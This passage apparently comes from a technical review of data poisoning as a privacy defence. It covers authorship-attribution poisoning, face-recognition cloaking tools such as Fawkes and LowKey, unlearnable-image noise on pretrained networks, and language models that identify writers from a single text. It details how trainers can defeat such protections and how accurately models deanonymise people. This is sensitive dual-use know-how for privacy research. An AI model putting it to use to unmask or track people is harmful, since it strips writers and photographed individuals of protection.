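| Own style, with shortcut | (0, 0) | (0.6, 1.8) | 63% |
| Own style, with shortcut | (5, 0) | (5.1, 0.3) | nearly 100% |
| Other author's style, no shortcut | (0, 0) | (−6, 0) | 0% |
| Other author's style, no shortcut | (5, 0) | (−6, 0) | 0% |
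| Other author's style, with shortcut | (0, 0) | (−0.6, 1.8) | 37% |
| Other author's style, with shortcut | (5, 0) | (3.9, 3.3) | 88% |

The shortcut lets the warm-started model fit the contradictory texts while keeping most of its old rule. So a poisoner who wants to overwrite what a model has learned should avoid giving it such a shortcut.

There is some evidence that language models respond differently to contradictory facts than to new ones. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained models from the GPT family on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. When the later facts concerned new subjects, the models kept most of the old ones. When the later facts contradicted what the models had learned, the models also lost old facts unrelated to the contradictions. The two-weight calculation doesn't capture this wider loss, because the only thing its model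 can lose is the rule that the poison contradicts. Contradictory facts also took twice as many passes through the data to learn when the researchers updated all the weights. A large first gradient therefore doesn't mean that learning will be quick overall, since the model has to undo one answer before it can learn another.

### Old weights and retained clean data

So far, the trainer has continued on poisoned texts alone. Now suppose that the trainer keeps the clean texts as well. Take the contradictory poison without a shortcut and let r be the poison rate. The average loss is

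(1 − r) ln(1 + e⁻ʷ) + r ln(1 + eʷ)

where w is the style weight. Its only minimum is at

w = ln((1 − r)/r)

This formula gives 1.10 at a 25% poison rate, 0 at 50% and −1.10 at 75%. It does not include the starting weight, so with enough training, warm and cold starts give the same result. The model ends up with the correct rule if most texts are clean and the reversed rule if most are poisoned.

Weights from earlier clean training therefore help against redundant poison, even if the trainer has thrown away every clean text, but contradictory poison overwrites them. Clean texts kept in the training data help against contradictory poison as long as they outnumber it, even if the trainer starts again from scratch.

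A much smaller share of clean texts may be enough against redundant poison, because a model can fit both clean and poisoned texts by relying on style. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) covers the related case of a trainer cycling repeatedly through several datasets that a single linear rule can fit. Gradient descent then approaches the same solution as training on all of them together. In the two-weight example, that solution gives the shortcut no weight if there are plenty of clean texts. The theorem does not apply to contradictory poison, because no rule can fit both datasets, or to UPTON's incremental release, because the trainer receives no new clean batches.

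Measurements on language models also suggest that a little old data can go a long way. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text, including the Enron emails. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on the original pretraining data, and fitted it with

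increase in loss = A · Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ + E

Here D is the amount of new text, N is the size of the model, and p is the share of pretraining data mixed into the new text. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with model size. For the Enron emails, B is 1,560 and α is 0.46, so mixing in 1% of old data divides the main term by about 3.6. Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is generally enough to prevent forgetting.

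These new texts differed from the pretraining data but did not systematically contradict it. If 99% of the texts were contradictory poison, the formula for w would give −4.6, and the remaining 1% of clean texts would not preserve the old rule.

### Counting the names in one author's region

UPTON involves many authors, so it matters which wrong author is chosen. The second simplified model concerns the activist's region, the part of the classifier's feature space where her clean texts lie. Suppose that each of K authors has the same number of texts, the same share r of each author's texts is poisoned, and every edit moves a text all the way into its target's region. The classifier gives each region the name that occurs there most often.

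With sample-wide poisoning, another author's edited texts spread over K − 1 wrong regions. The activist's region therefore receives a share r/(K − 1) of the critic's texts, the same share of the columnist's, and so on, while a share 1 − r of her own texts remains there. Another name becomes more common than hers only if

r/(K − 1) > 1 − r, or r > (K − 1)/K

That threshold is 90% for 10 authors and 98.4% for 62. With class-wide poisoning, all of the critic's edited texts might move into her region, which would lower the threshold to 50%. The table shows the counts for 10 authors with 100 texts each.

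| Poison rate | Activist's own clean texts | Sample-wide: texts under each other name | Class-wide: texts under the critic's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 5.6 | 50 |
| 75% | 25 | 8.3 | 75 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 100% | 0 | 11.1 | 100 |

Research on wrong labels has found the same thresholds. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved the (K − 1)/K limit for loss functions with a certain symmetry. Priebe, Huang and colleagues extended it to a broad class of neural networks, given enough data, in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022). In their tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, accuracy fell very slowly until the share of wrong labels reached the limit. When they instead changed each label to one fixed wrong class, the limit was 50%.

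The wrong labels need not be spread evenly. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports a test on handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every clean one and some wrong labels more common than others. The networks still did well as long as the correct label was the most common by at least a small margin.

In all these experiments, the training set mixed clean and noisy examples from the start, so retained clean data can defeat scattered poison without a warm start. If the trainer keeps the clean texts, the count also explains why sample-wide poisoning fails in UPTON's warm start at a 75% poison rate.

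This explanation does not account for two of UPTON's other results. At a 25% poison rate, class-wide poisoning should fail because the activist's region contains three of her own texts for every one by the critic, but it still cuts RoBERTa's accuracy to between 42% and 58%. In a cold start, where there are no clean texts, sample-wide poisoning should leave RoBERTa unable to recognise any author, but it still reaches 59% to 71% accuracy.

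The cold-start result probably means that the edits don't move texts as far as assumed in the count. A new model can still learn from the remaining habits, which are labeled with the right name.

The count also assumes that the circle Wang and colleagues aim for actually closes, so that somebody's texts move into the activist's region. If each author's target were simply a random other author, the chance that nobody's texts move into a particular region would be

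((K − 2)/(K − 1))ᴷ⁻¹

This is 35% for 10 authors, 36% for 62 and 37% for 100. A model that still recognised those authors and nobody else would have an accuracy close to the roughly 35% that UPTON reports. The match could easily be a coincidence, since UPTON chooses targets by similarity, not at random. Separate accuracy figures for each author would help show whether it is.

### Forgetting as an explanation

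Class-wide poisoning at a 25% rate is easier to explain if the trainer leaves out the clean texts in the second round. Every new gradient then comes from poisoned text, and the poison rate only determines how many poisoned texts there are. On IMDb10, a 25% rate would mean training on about 333 poisoned reviews after 1,000 clean ones. These could be enough to overwrite part of what the model has learned, and larger amounts would overwrite more, which matches the pattern in RoBERTa's results. Wang and colleagues also describe the incremental test as retraining the clean model on poisoned batches, which is consistent with this explanation.

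But it makes the failure of sample-wide poisoning harder to explain, since no clean texts remain to outnumber the scattered ones. The result then depends on whether the errors from different texts agree. If 90 of the activist's texts are edited, with ten pushed towards each of nine other authors, whatever remains of her own habits appears under her name 90 times, but the columnist's habits appear only ten times. The pushes towards different authors largely cancel out, while those towards her own habits add up. If all 90 texts are instead pushed towards the columnist, his or her habits also appear under the activist's name 90 times. Meanwhile, another author's texts may pair the activist's habits with that author's name.

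Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, observed a similar difference between concentrated and scattered data. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on facts about new people. When the answers to the new facts overlapped with those of both sets, the model slowly forgot both. When they overlapped only with B's, the model quickly lost the ability to recall A, partly recovered it without seeing A again, and finally began to forget A slowly.

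Palit and colleagues explain the sudden loss with a small memory model. Each fact has an internal representation h, and all facts share some structure, whose strength is α. While the model learns new facts, the representations of old ones change at a rate of approximately

dh/dt = −α · δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error gradient over the new facts. If the errors point in different directions, the average is small. If they agree, all the old representations shift together, and the model favours the new answers. The facts in A are still there, because their positions relative to one another have hardly changed. In many networks, a normalisation layer keeps the overall size of each representation fixed. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this layer causes the shared shift to shrink again, and A becomes accessible. Separate small changes to each fact keep accumulating, however,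 and these cause the lasting loss.

This is only a partial analogy for UPTON, because the new biographies do not contradict the old ones. Class-wide errors are also consistent within one author's texts but differ between authors, so they are unlikely to shift all the representations in the same way. Still, Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update, so low accuracy does not prove that poison has erased what a model learned. Nobody appears to have tried this on a poisoned attribution model, so it is unclear how much of UPTON's damage is permanent.

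### Where deep networks behave differently

The two-weight calculation treats style and shortcut as fixed features and changes only their weights. Training a deep network also changes the features. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that earlier layers mostly help encode the shortcut and later layers mostly lose the real feature, though neither process is confined to one layer. Poison that looks redundant at first might therefore still damage the features the old rule depends on.

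Forgetting can also be much faster than the calculation suggests. With redundant poison, the steps in direction (1, 3) never reduce the style weight. But *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that updates for a new task tend to point in the directions that raise the old task's loss most steeply, so ordinary new training affects old knowledge much as a deliberate attack would.

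Even with clean data, Ash and Adams found that warm-starting reduced accuracy much less in logistic regression, the type of model in the two-weight calculation, than in a deep network. Logistic regression lost less than a point on the same photographs, and a small neural network lost between 1.6 and 3.3 points, depending on the training method. The calculation therefore leaves out most of the loss that warm-starting causes in deep networks.

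They also found that new pictures produced much larger gradients than pictures the deep network had already been trained on, although both came from the same dataset. A network can be confident about a training example because it has memorised it, and that confidence may not extend to new examples. The factor of 0.0067 depends on the assumption that it does. A warm-started attribution model might be less confident about the activist's new posts than about her old ones, which would give even redundant poison more influence.

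The warm-start penalty also depends on the training settings. When Ash and Adams tried different step sizes and batch sizes, the warm-started networks that did as well as fresh ones had final weights with little correlation to their starting weights. They had largely lost what they learned in the first round, and they took about as long to train as the fresh ones. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) trained a network on 1,000 photographs and then on the whole of CIFAR-10. The step size normally shrank by 3% with each pass through the data. Resetting it to its original value before the second round removed the warm-start penalty completely. In the two-weight calculation, by contrast, the step size, if small, affects only how fast training goes.

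A trainer might therefore reduce the influence of the old weights to learn better from new data. Ash and Adams propose shrinking all the weights by a factor λ and adding a little noise before each new round of training. At λ = 0.6, their network was as accurate as one trained from scratch and took much less time to train. They did not test this on poisoned data, but the two-weight calculation suggests that shrinking the weights too much could make poison more harmful. If we ignore the noise, λ = 0.6 turns the starting weights (5, 0) into (3, 0), and redundant poison still does almost no harm. Accuracy falls to 93% at λ = 0.3 and to 74% at λ = 0.1, because the model starts out less confident and training then gives the shortcut more weight.

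## Trainers who keep an old model or wait for a better one

So far, we have assumed that the trainer trains on whatever text arrives and uses the resulting model. But a trainer can also refuse new data, go back to an old model, or store the data until a better method comes along. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that, because trainers have these options, people can't protect themselves from face recognition by poisoning their photographs, however cleverly they alter them.

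### A game in rounds

Their argument starts with a one-round game. The poisoner slightly alters some labelled photographs of their own face, the trainer trains a model on them, and the model is then tested on an unaltered photograph. The poisoner wins if the model fails to recognise that photograph and the altered ones still look close to the originals. UPTON's cold start is the same kind of game, played with text.

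In practice, people keep posting photographs and companies keep collecting them, so the second game has many rounds. In each round, the poisoner releases new photographs, and the trainer can use them along with those from earlier rounds. Both can change their methods between rounds, but only the trainer can apply a new method to old photographs, because the poisoner can't alter the copies the trainer already has. Old photographs also stay useful for a long time, because a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

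A trainer can wait for a better model and use it on old photographs. Suppose people use a poisoning tool throughout 2021, and in 2022 someone publishes a recognition method that the tool doesn't fool. The trainer can apply the new method to the photographs from 2021 and ignore later ones, which may contain better poison. Improving the tool then makes no difference, at least until people's faces have changed a lot. The trainer doesn't need to know about the poison, since they would want to upgrade to a better model anyway.

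A trainer who doesn't want to wait can adapt to the tool. If the tool is public, the trainer can run it on photographs of other people and train a model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. The poisoner can't adapt this way, because the trainer's model is usually secret and the poisoner may never find out whether the poison worked. A tool might resist this kind of training if it altered each user's photographs in a different, secret way. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider designing such a tool an open problem, and the retroactive strategy could still defeat it.

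### Fawkes and LowKey

They tested the argument on two public tools. Face recognition systems typically use a feature extractor, a network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. Photographs of the same person should have similar embeddings. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a tool of the same name, which changes the pixels of a photograph so that its embedding moves towards another person's. It solves

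min over δ of Dist(Φ(x′), Φ(x + δ)) + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0)

Here x is the user's photograph, x′ a photograph of the other person, δ the change, and Φ the surrogate extractor. Dist is the distance between two embeddings. The second term adds a penalty, weighted by λ, when the visibility of the change, |δ|, exceeds a limit ρ.

From a random set of candidates, Fawkes picks the person whose embeddings differ most from the user's. UPTON instead picks the author it can reach by replacing the fewest words, because each replacement makes the text worse. Changing pixels can move an embedding much further before anyone notices. A model trained on the altered photographs associates the user's name with a distant region of the embedding space, so it labels an ordinary photograph of the user with the name of someone closer. This only works if the model can recognize enough other people. In one test, Fawkes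 succeeded 68% of the time when the model could recognize two people and more than 99% of the time when it could recognize more than six.

*LowKey* (2021) takes the same basic approach but designs its changes against several surrogate models at once. *Fawkes* acknowledges that a later workaround could expose photographs that people altered years before, and *LowKey* warns that specially engineered systems may get around its protection.

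### Results with older and newer models

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. One celebrity at a time played the poisoner. The trainer collected altered versions of 70% of that person's photographs and unaltered photographs of the other 529 people. A fixed extractor computed the embeddings, and each new photograph got the name attached to the closest embedding in the trainer's collection. The error rate is the share of the poisoner's remaining, unaltered photographs that got the wrong name, averaged over 20 celebrities. The extractor has already learned to compare faces, but the trainer has no clean photograph of the poisoner, so this is a cold start for that person.

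With WebFace, an older extractor, the error rate was 55% to 77% for people who used the tools, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing. The first version of Fawkes (0.3) had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, but it raised the error rate substantially only for WebFace, its surrogate. Version 1.0 produced a 100% error rate against its new surrogate, Celeb1M, and worked against several other established extractors. It failed against MagFace, an extractor from March 2021, while LowKey worked even against MagFace.

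LowKey was less effective against CLIP. Without any training specifically on faces, CLIP recognised 83% of clean photographs, and its error rate under LowKey was 29%. Fine-tuning it on faces raised its clean accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to the poison. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then kept part of the old model by averaging the two sets of weights, with 60% from the fine-tuned model and 40% from the original. The averaged model had 92% clean accuracy and a 16% error rate under LowKey, so the poison still doubled the number of errors, but the model recognised the poisoner about five times out of six.

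*FaceCure*, the code that co-author Florian Tramèr released for these experiments, gives separate error rates for one celebrity.

| Trainer's extractor | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|
| WebFace | 97% | 94% |
| Celeb1M | 100% | – |
| MagFace | 0% | 100% |
| CLIP | – | 24% |
| After adaptive training | 3% | 3% |

This celebrity was better protected than average against WebFace, so the first row is a favourable case for the poison, but the low figures in the last row are typical. For the adaptive strategy, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on photographs of up to 265 celebrities and trained an extractor to recognise each person in both the original and altered photographs. When they tested it on people whose photographs they had not used to train it, the tools no longer gave any protection. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper, reports an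 error rate of 5–8% for everyone, whether or not they had used a tool.

The trainer can also learn to spot altered photographs. A detector trained on photographs of 25 celebrities found 99.8% of the altered photographs of 20 other people, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were altered. The trainer could discard the flagged photographs and keep any clean ones of the same person. A detector trained only on photographs altered with Fawkes also worked well on those altered with LowKey, but one trained only on LowKey photographs found 44% of the Fawkes ones.

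These results show that poison designed for one model can fail against another. They are weaker evidence that poison fails over time, because Fawkes 0.3 also failed against extractors older than itself, and Fawkes 1.0 came out a month after MagFace. A test on ImageNet gives more direct evidence. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered pictures to fool four models from around 2015, then tested 14 other models on those pictures. A model from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered pictures correctly, and one from October 2020 classified 57% correctly. Accuracy rose unevenly between those dates, and the 2020 model still did much better on clean pictures, classifying 83% correctly. None of the models trained on the altered pictures, so the experiment measures only whether old alterations still fool new models at test time.

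Switching to a better tool didn't restore protection either. The new Fawkes poison alone had produced a 100% error rate on Celeb1M, but the rate was 6% when half of a person's photographs carried the old poison and half the new one. The old poison had little effect on Celeb1M, so the photographs carrying it were almost as useful to the trainer as clean ones.

### When clean photographs are already public

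Most people who might use these tools already have unaltered photographs online. DIYPhotography's *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that Fawkes is still available, and anyone who starts using it now may have many years of such photographs online. In the *Fawkes* paper's test of this situation, the protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photographs in the training data were unaltered.

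The Fawkes team answered, according to UChicago CS, that altered photographs would eventually outnumber the old ones. But someone with 200 unaltered photographs online would have to post more than 1,100 altered ones to bring the unaltered share down to 15%. Adding altered photographs helps even less when the trainer looks for the closest match, because a single unaltered photograph can be the closest one however many altered ones there are. That is probably why one unaltered photograph weakened users' protection so much in Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' tests. The trainer could also use only photographs from before the first poisoning tools came out.

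*Fawkes* suggests opening a second account with pictures of a different face, altered so that their embeddings lie close to those of the user's real photographs. This kept the protection rate above 87% as long as unaltered photographs made up less than 31% of the user's total, but that result assumed the user knew which extractor the trainer had. With pictures designed for four possible extractors at once, the rate stayed above 65%.

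*FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) describes a scheme designed to protect people whose photographs companies have already scraped. Other users alter their own photographs to serve as decoys, with embeddings close to those of the person who needs protection. A search for that person then returns many other people. When every decoy imitated the same photograph, the closest match was still the right person 80–90% of the time. When each decoy imitated a randomly chosen photograph, this fell to about 20%.

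The scheme needs a lot of cooperation. Evtimov and colleagues estimate that helpers need two to four decoys for every clean photograph if they have access to the trainer's model. The researchers needed 36 decoys per clean photograph, and more visible alterations, to push the identification rate below 10% on Microsoft's Azure face service, whose model they could not inspect. For someone with 200 clean photographs, that means 7,200 decoys. The tests covered only 19 people, and Evtimov and colleagues call the scheme "absolutely not sufficient" for anyone who needs to avoid discovery altogether. It also puts helpers at risk, because a search may identify one of them instead if too many of the decoys come from that person.

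In both FoggySight and UPTON's circle, other people's material fills the protected person's region. This can work after clean data has become public if the trainer keeps adding new data, but not against a trainer who ignores everything posted after the scheme began.

### The same strategies with text

In a warm start, the activist's scraper could use a simple version of the retroactive strategy by setting aside 20 old posts whose authors are known for certain and testing each new model on them before using it. A model with 95% accuracy would get 12 or fewer right only about three times in a million. A model with 40% accuracy, which is typical of UPTON's class-wide results, would get 13 or more right about 2% of the time, so 20 posts are usually enough to notice the drop. The scraper can then go back to the old model, having wasted only the training of the new one.

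A scraper in a cold start can't easily do this. If the platform has edited everything the activist ever published, any posts the scraper sets aside will contain the same kinds of edits as the training data. The poisoned model would probably do well on them, and the scraper would have no reason to suspect anything. This difference could matter more in practice than how the old weights respond to poison.

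The old model might also expose the poison directly. If UPTON's edits work on this model as they do on the surrogate, it will attribute most of the activist's new posts to the columnist, even though the activist's name is on them. An ordinary change in her style probably wouldn't cause the model to suddenly attribute most of her posts to one other writer.

A scraper who has kept only the poisoned model might reverse the swaps between authors, as described earlier, but might gain little accuracy. Suppose the model attributes 35% of each author's clean posts to the right person, 50% to one wrong person and 15% to others, and that wrong person is different for each author. Reversing the swaps would raise accuracy from 35% to 50%. The scraper could also correct the names on the poisoned training texts and train again. All of this is untested inference. Wang and colleagues do not report which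 wrong authors their models named, so the errors may be too scattered for the correction to work.

The adaptive strategy might also work against UPTON. UPTON runs on the publishing platform, but a scraper could open several accounts, post texts and compare the published versions with the originals. This would give the scraper pairs of clean and edited texts without access to the platform's surrogate. Nobody appears to have tried this either.

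These strategies would probably work less well for text than for faces. A writer's style and subjects can change within a few years, so an old model may become less accurate. An attribution model with a fixed list of names also can't identify anyone who joined after its training. The scraper needs new data for those writers, and if the platform edits all their posts, each of them is a cold start. The scraper could keep the old model for established writers and use a new one for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues use a similar system for faces, which tries MagFace first and switches to a more resistant model when MagFace's confidence is low. But an attribution model can give a wrong answer with high confidence for a writer who wasn't in its training data, so the scraper might not know when to switch.

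Many trainers may not check at all. A trainer who automatically retrains a model every week and never tests it on verified texts would behave like the one in UPTON's warm start, where class-wide poisoning did serious damage. The game in rounds shows what a careful trainer can do, but it is hard to say how many are careful. According to ICLR Blogposts, the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept that no technical solution might exist. The post favours technical tools as a temporary measure until legislation catches up, whereas Radiya-Dixit and colleagues put their hopes in legislation alone.

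### Language models that already know the writer

A scraper may no longer need to train an attribution model. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave general-purpose language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates.

One test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Giving it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. The same model identified the usernames behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. It identified 69% of comments by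 users who had posted or commented more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, compared with 2% of comments by users with no earlier activity there.

Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing a model had probably seen in pretraining. Desai and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%, so an investigator could rely on those answers and ignore the less confident ones.

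For a well-known writer, general pretraining thus has much the same effect as a warm start, even though nobody intended to train an attribution model. The activist's ten years of signed posts may already have shaped a pretrained model's weights. Deleting the posts now would not change existing models. It could affect only future ones, and their developers may still have copies.

Desai and colleagues did not test poisoning, so it is unclear whether edits to her future signed posts would confuse later models. UPTON's synonyms might not be enough, because they don't change a writer's subjects, opinions and expertise, which the models use as well as style. In a test on 34 recent papers, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named an author 12% of the time from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

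Desai and colleagues tested authorship obfuscation, which is not poisoning, by having a language model paraphrase each anonymous text to hide the author's style. This lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 16.8% to 10.4%. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it identified 32 before paraphrasing and still identified an average of 27.5 afterwards.

Keeping an old model is also harder when someone else owns it. A scraper who uses a company's model over the internet loses access if the company withdraws it. Anyone can save a copy of an open-weight model, but the only one in this part of the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named just 5% of the ICML reviewers.

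People who have published very little under their own names are still in something like a cold start. The models usually failed to identify unfamiliar writers because they had too little information about them. If these people start posting regularly, a platform could edit their signed posts from the first one. No experiment has yet shown whether that would keep future models from learning to recognise them.

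## Unlearnable images on random and pretrained networks

Pretraining can make a network harder to poison, even if the pretraining data didn't include the people or objects in the poisoned data. The best evidence comes from unlearnable images, which contain faint noise meant to make them useless for training. Most early tests trained networks from random weights, and the noise kept their accuracy close to chance. When Li and colleagues tried the same methods on networks pretrained on ImageNet, the noise lost most of its effect.

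### Noise that lowers the loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed adding error-minimising noise (EMN) to pictures before release. The poisoner solves

min over θ and δ of Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, δᵢ the noise and θ the weights of the surrogate model f. The limit ε is usually 8/255, so no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The poisoner alternates between training the surrogate on the noisy pictures and adjusting the noise, and both steps lower the loss. Each picture can have its own noise, or all pictures of a class can share one pattern.

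A poisoner can limit what a network learns by lowering the loss, because a picture with almost no loss produces almost no gradient. If the noise on every dog picture is enough to predict the label "dog", the network soon fits the training data through this shortcut and learns little from the dogs themselves. Pictures with such a shortcut are redundant poison.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarial training lets a network learn from pictures with error-minimising noise. In adversarial training, the trainer alters each picture slightly at every step to raise the loss as much as possible, then trains on the result. This teaches the network to ignore faint patterns. The paper introduces robust error-minimising noise (REM), which minimises the loss that remains after the trainer's alterations.

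### Pushing each class towards another

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, took a different approach. They train a surrogate F on clean pictures, fix its weights θ*, and solve

min over δ of Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ))

where g gives every class a different wrong class as its target. For CIFAR-10, they move three places along the list of classes, so cats become frogs and frogs become trucks in the surrogate's predictions. The labels stay the same, and a person looking at an altered cat still sees a cat.

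This is close to UPTON's class-wide poisoning, but g never assigns the same target to two classes. Each class's region therefore receives altered images from exactly one other class, and following the targets from any class eventually leads back to it. UPTON's majority rule guarantees neither property.

A ResNet-18, a common image network, trained from scratch on these pictures classified 7.25% of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. This is below the 10% expected from guessing because its errors are systematic. If the surrogate classifies altered dogs as cats, the new network classifies clean cats as dogs. An untargeted version of the method, which accepts any wrong class, was just as effective on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to 6.25%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, fixed targets lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the untargeted version lowered it only to 36.63%. Fowl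 and colleagues think this is because untargeted changes push pictures into a small number of classes, which makes the added features less useful for telling labels apart.

In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues gave each altered picture the label that the surrogate predicted for it. A ResNet-18 trained on the relabelled pictures reached 75.69% accuracy on clean ones, so the altered pictures still contained plenty of useful information, but it didn't match their original labels. They don't consider relabelling a practical defence, because the trainer would need the surrogate, and therefore the clean originals used to train it. But a trainer in a warm start already has a network trained on clean data, and might be able to use its predictions instead.

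### What the early tests leave out

Wang and colleagues say that existing poisoning methods tend not to work in a warm start, and they cite both of these papers, but neither paper tests a warm start. Fowl and colleagues specify that the trainer starts a new model from scratch, and Huang and colleagues don't include a network that has already learned the task from clean pictures.

Both papers do test mixtures of clean and altered data. Fowl and colleagues mention earlier scraping as one way a trainer might get the clean part. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures were clean, accuracy was 85.34%, compared with 82.30% for training on the clean tenth alone. When half were clean, it was 92.20%, compared with 92.48% for the clean half alone. Fowl and colleagues count the poison as effective if it adds little to what the trainer could learn from the clean pictures alone. That standard is sensible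 for people who want to keep their own pictures out of a model, but in these results the poison does almost no damage to what a network learns from the clean pictures. An altered picture of a cat still shows the cat's shape, so a network can probably fit both kinds of picture by relying on shape.

These experiments keep the clean data in the training set, so they do not show whether old weights alone would protect a network.

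Fowl and colleagues also tested face recognition, using photographs of 50 people who wanted protection and 10,525 who did not. They altered all the training photographs of the 50 and trained a new network on everyone's photographs. Accuracy on clean photographs of the 50 fell from 86% to 8%, while error-minimising noise reduced it to 16%. This was a cold start for the 50 because the training data contained clean photographs only of other people.

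### The same methods on pretrained networks

Li and colleagues compared seven methods on CIFAR-10, with noise on every training picture. The table covers EMN, REM, four later methods for making unlearnable images (TUE, LSP, GUE and 14A), and BAIT, Li and colleagues' own method for pretrained networks. All figures are ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures, so lower figures mean more effective poisoning.

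| Noise in the training pictures | Random starting weights | ImageNet-pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| EMN | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| REM | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| 14A | 41.34% | 65.70% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

TUE kept the random network's accuracy almost exactly at chance but lowered the pretrained network's by less than 1.5 percentage points. GUE seems to be an exception among the older methods, but only on this network. With GUE, the deeper ResNet-50 reached 12.97% accuracy from random weights and 71.42% from pretrained ones.

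The two columns probably reflect different training settings, which makes them harder to compare. Li and colleagues' random-weight figures for EMN are identical on all four networks to those Huang and colleagues published five years earlier, so they probably come from that paper, which used different settings. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained networks with a small step size of 0.001. This gave only 84.10% accuracy even on clean images, whereas Fowl and colleagues got 94.56% from a ResNet-18 with random starting weights. Small steps keep a network close to its starting weights, so some of the pretrained networks' resistance may come from the step size. But when Li and colleagues plotted accuracy on EMN during training from random weights, it stayed low throughout, so the settings probably affect the size of the gap more than its direction.

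Li and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining within one network, ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers. They replaced the pretrained blocks with random ones step by step until nothing pretrained remained, and accuracy on clean images fell steadily. A partly pretrained network therefore gets part of the benefit.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, by adding up the size of the change in each pass through the data. On EMN pictures, a random network's weights moved very little, as one would expect if the noise quickly brings the loss close to zero. A pretrained network's weights moved about as far as they did on clean pictures, and its training and test accuracy rose together. They conclude that the pretrained network was learning the real content of the pictures. The test accuracy is stronger evidence for this than the weight movement, because weights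 can also move far while a network learns something useless. The earlier calculation with a stronger true feature correctly predicts that pretraining helps, but it also predicts that the weights move less, since a stronger feature brings the loss down sooner.

### How close the pretraining is to the task

ImageNet has many pictures of CIFAR-10 classes such as dogs, cats, birds and ships, so these tests may be nearly warm starts, like the earlier one with cats and dogs. Li and colleagues' other experiments suggest that this overlap explains part of the resistance.

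The networks were pretrained on either CIFAR-100, which has small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, or SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers. They were then trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Noise in the CIFAR-10 pictures | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | Pretrained on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| EMN | 48.58% | 28.33% |
| TUE | 82.26% | 49.00% |
| REM | 60.88% | 37.91% |
| LSP | 60.64% | 38.53% |
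| GUE | 27.05% | 15.55% |
| BAIT | 20.58% | 9.75% |

For every method, accuracy was higher after the more closely related pretraining. But Li and colleagues don't report clean accuracies for these networks, and pretraining on house numbers may also be worse preparation for clean CIFAR-10.

Features a network learned from one set of objects seem to help it learn from noisy pictures of others. In another test, Li and colleagues pretrained a network on 100 ImageNet classes and then trained it on noisy pictures from 100 different ones. Accuracy was between 37.72% and 59.44% with the older methods and 24.22% with BAIT, compared with 1% by chance. However, they had designed the noise on CIFAR-10, so it may have been weaker than noise made for these pictures.

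### Early layers as a filter

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* tests which pretrained layers provide the resistance by freezing some of the four blocks in a pretrained ResNet-18 and training the rest on altered CIFAR-10 images. The table shows three of the methods. AR generates its noise without a surrogate model.

| Noise | Random weights, nothing frozen | Pretrained, last two blocks frozen | Pretrained, first two blocks frozen |
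|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| EMN | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| REM | 17.25% | 24.83% | 45.76% |
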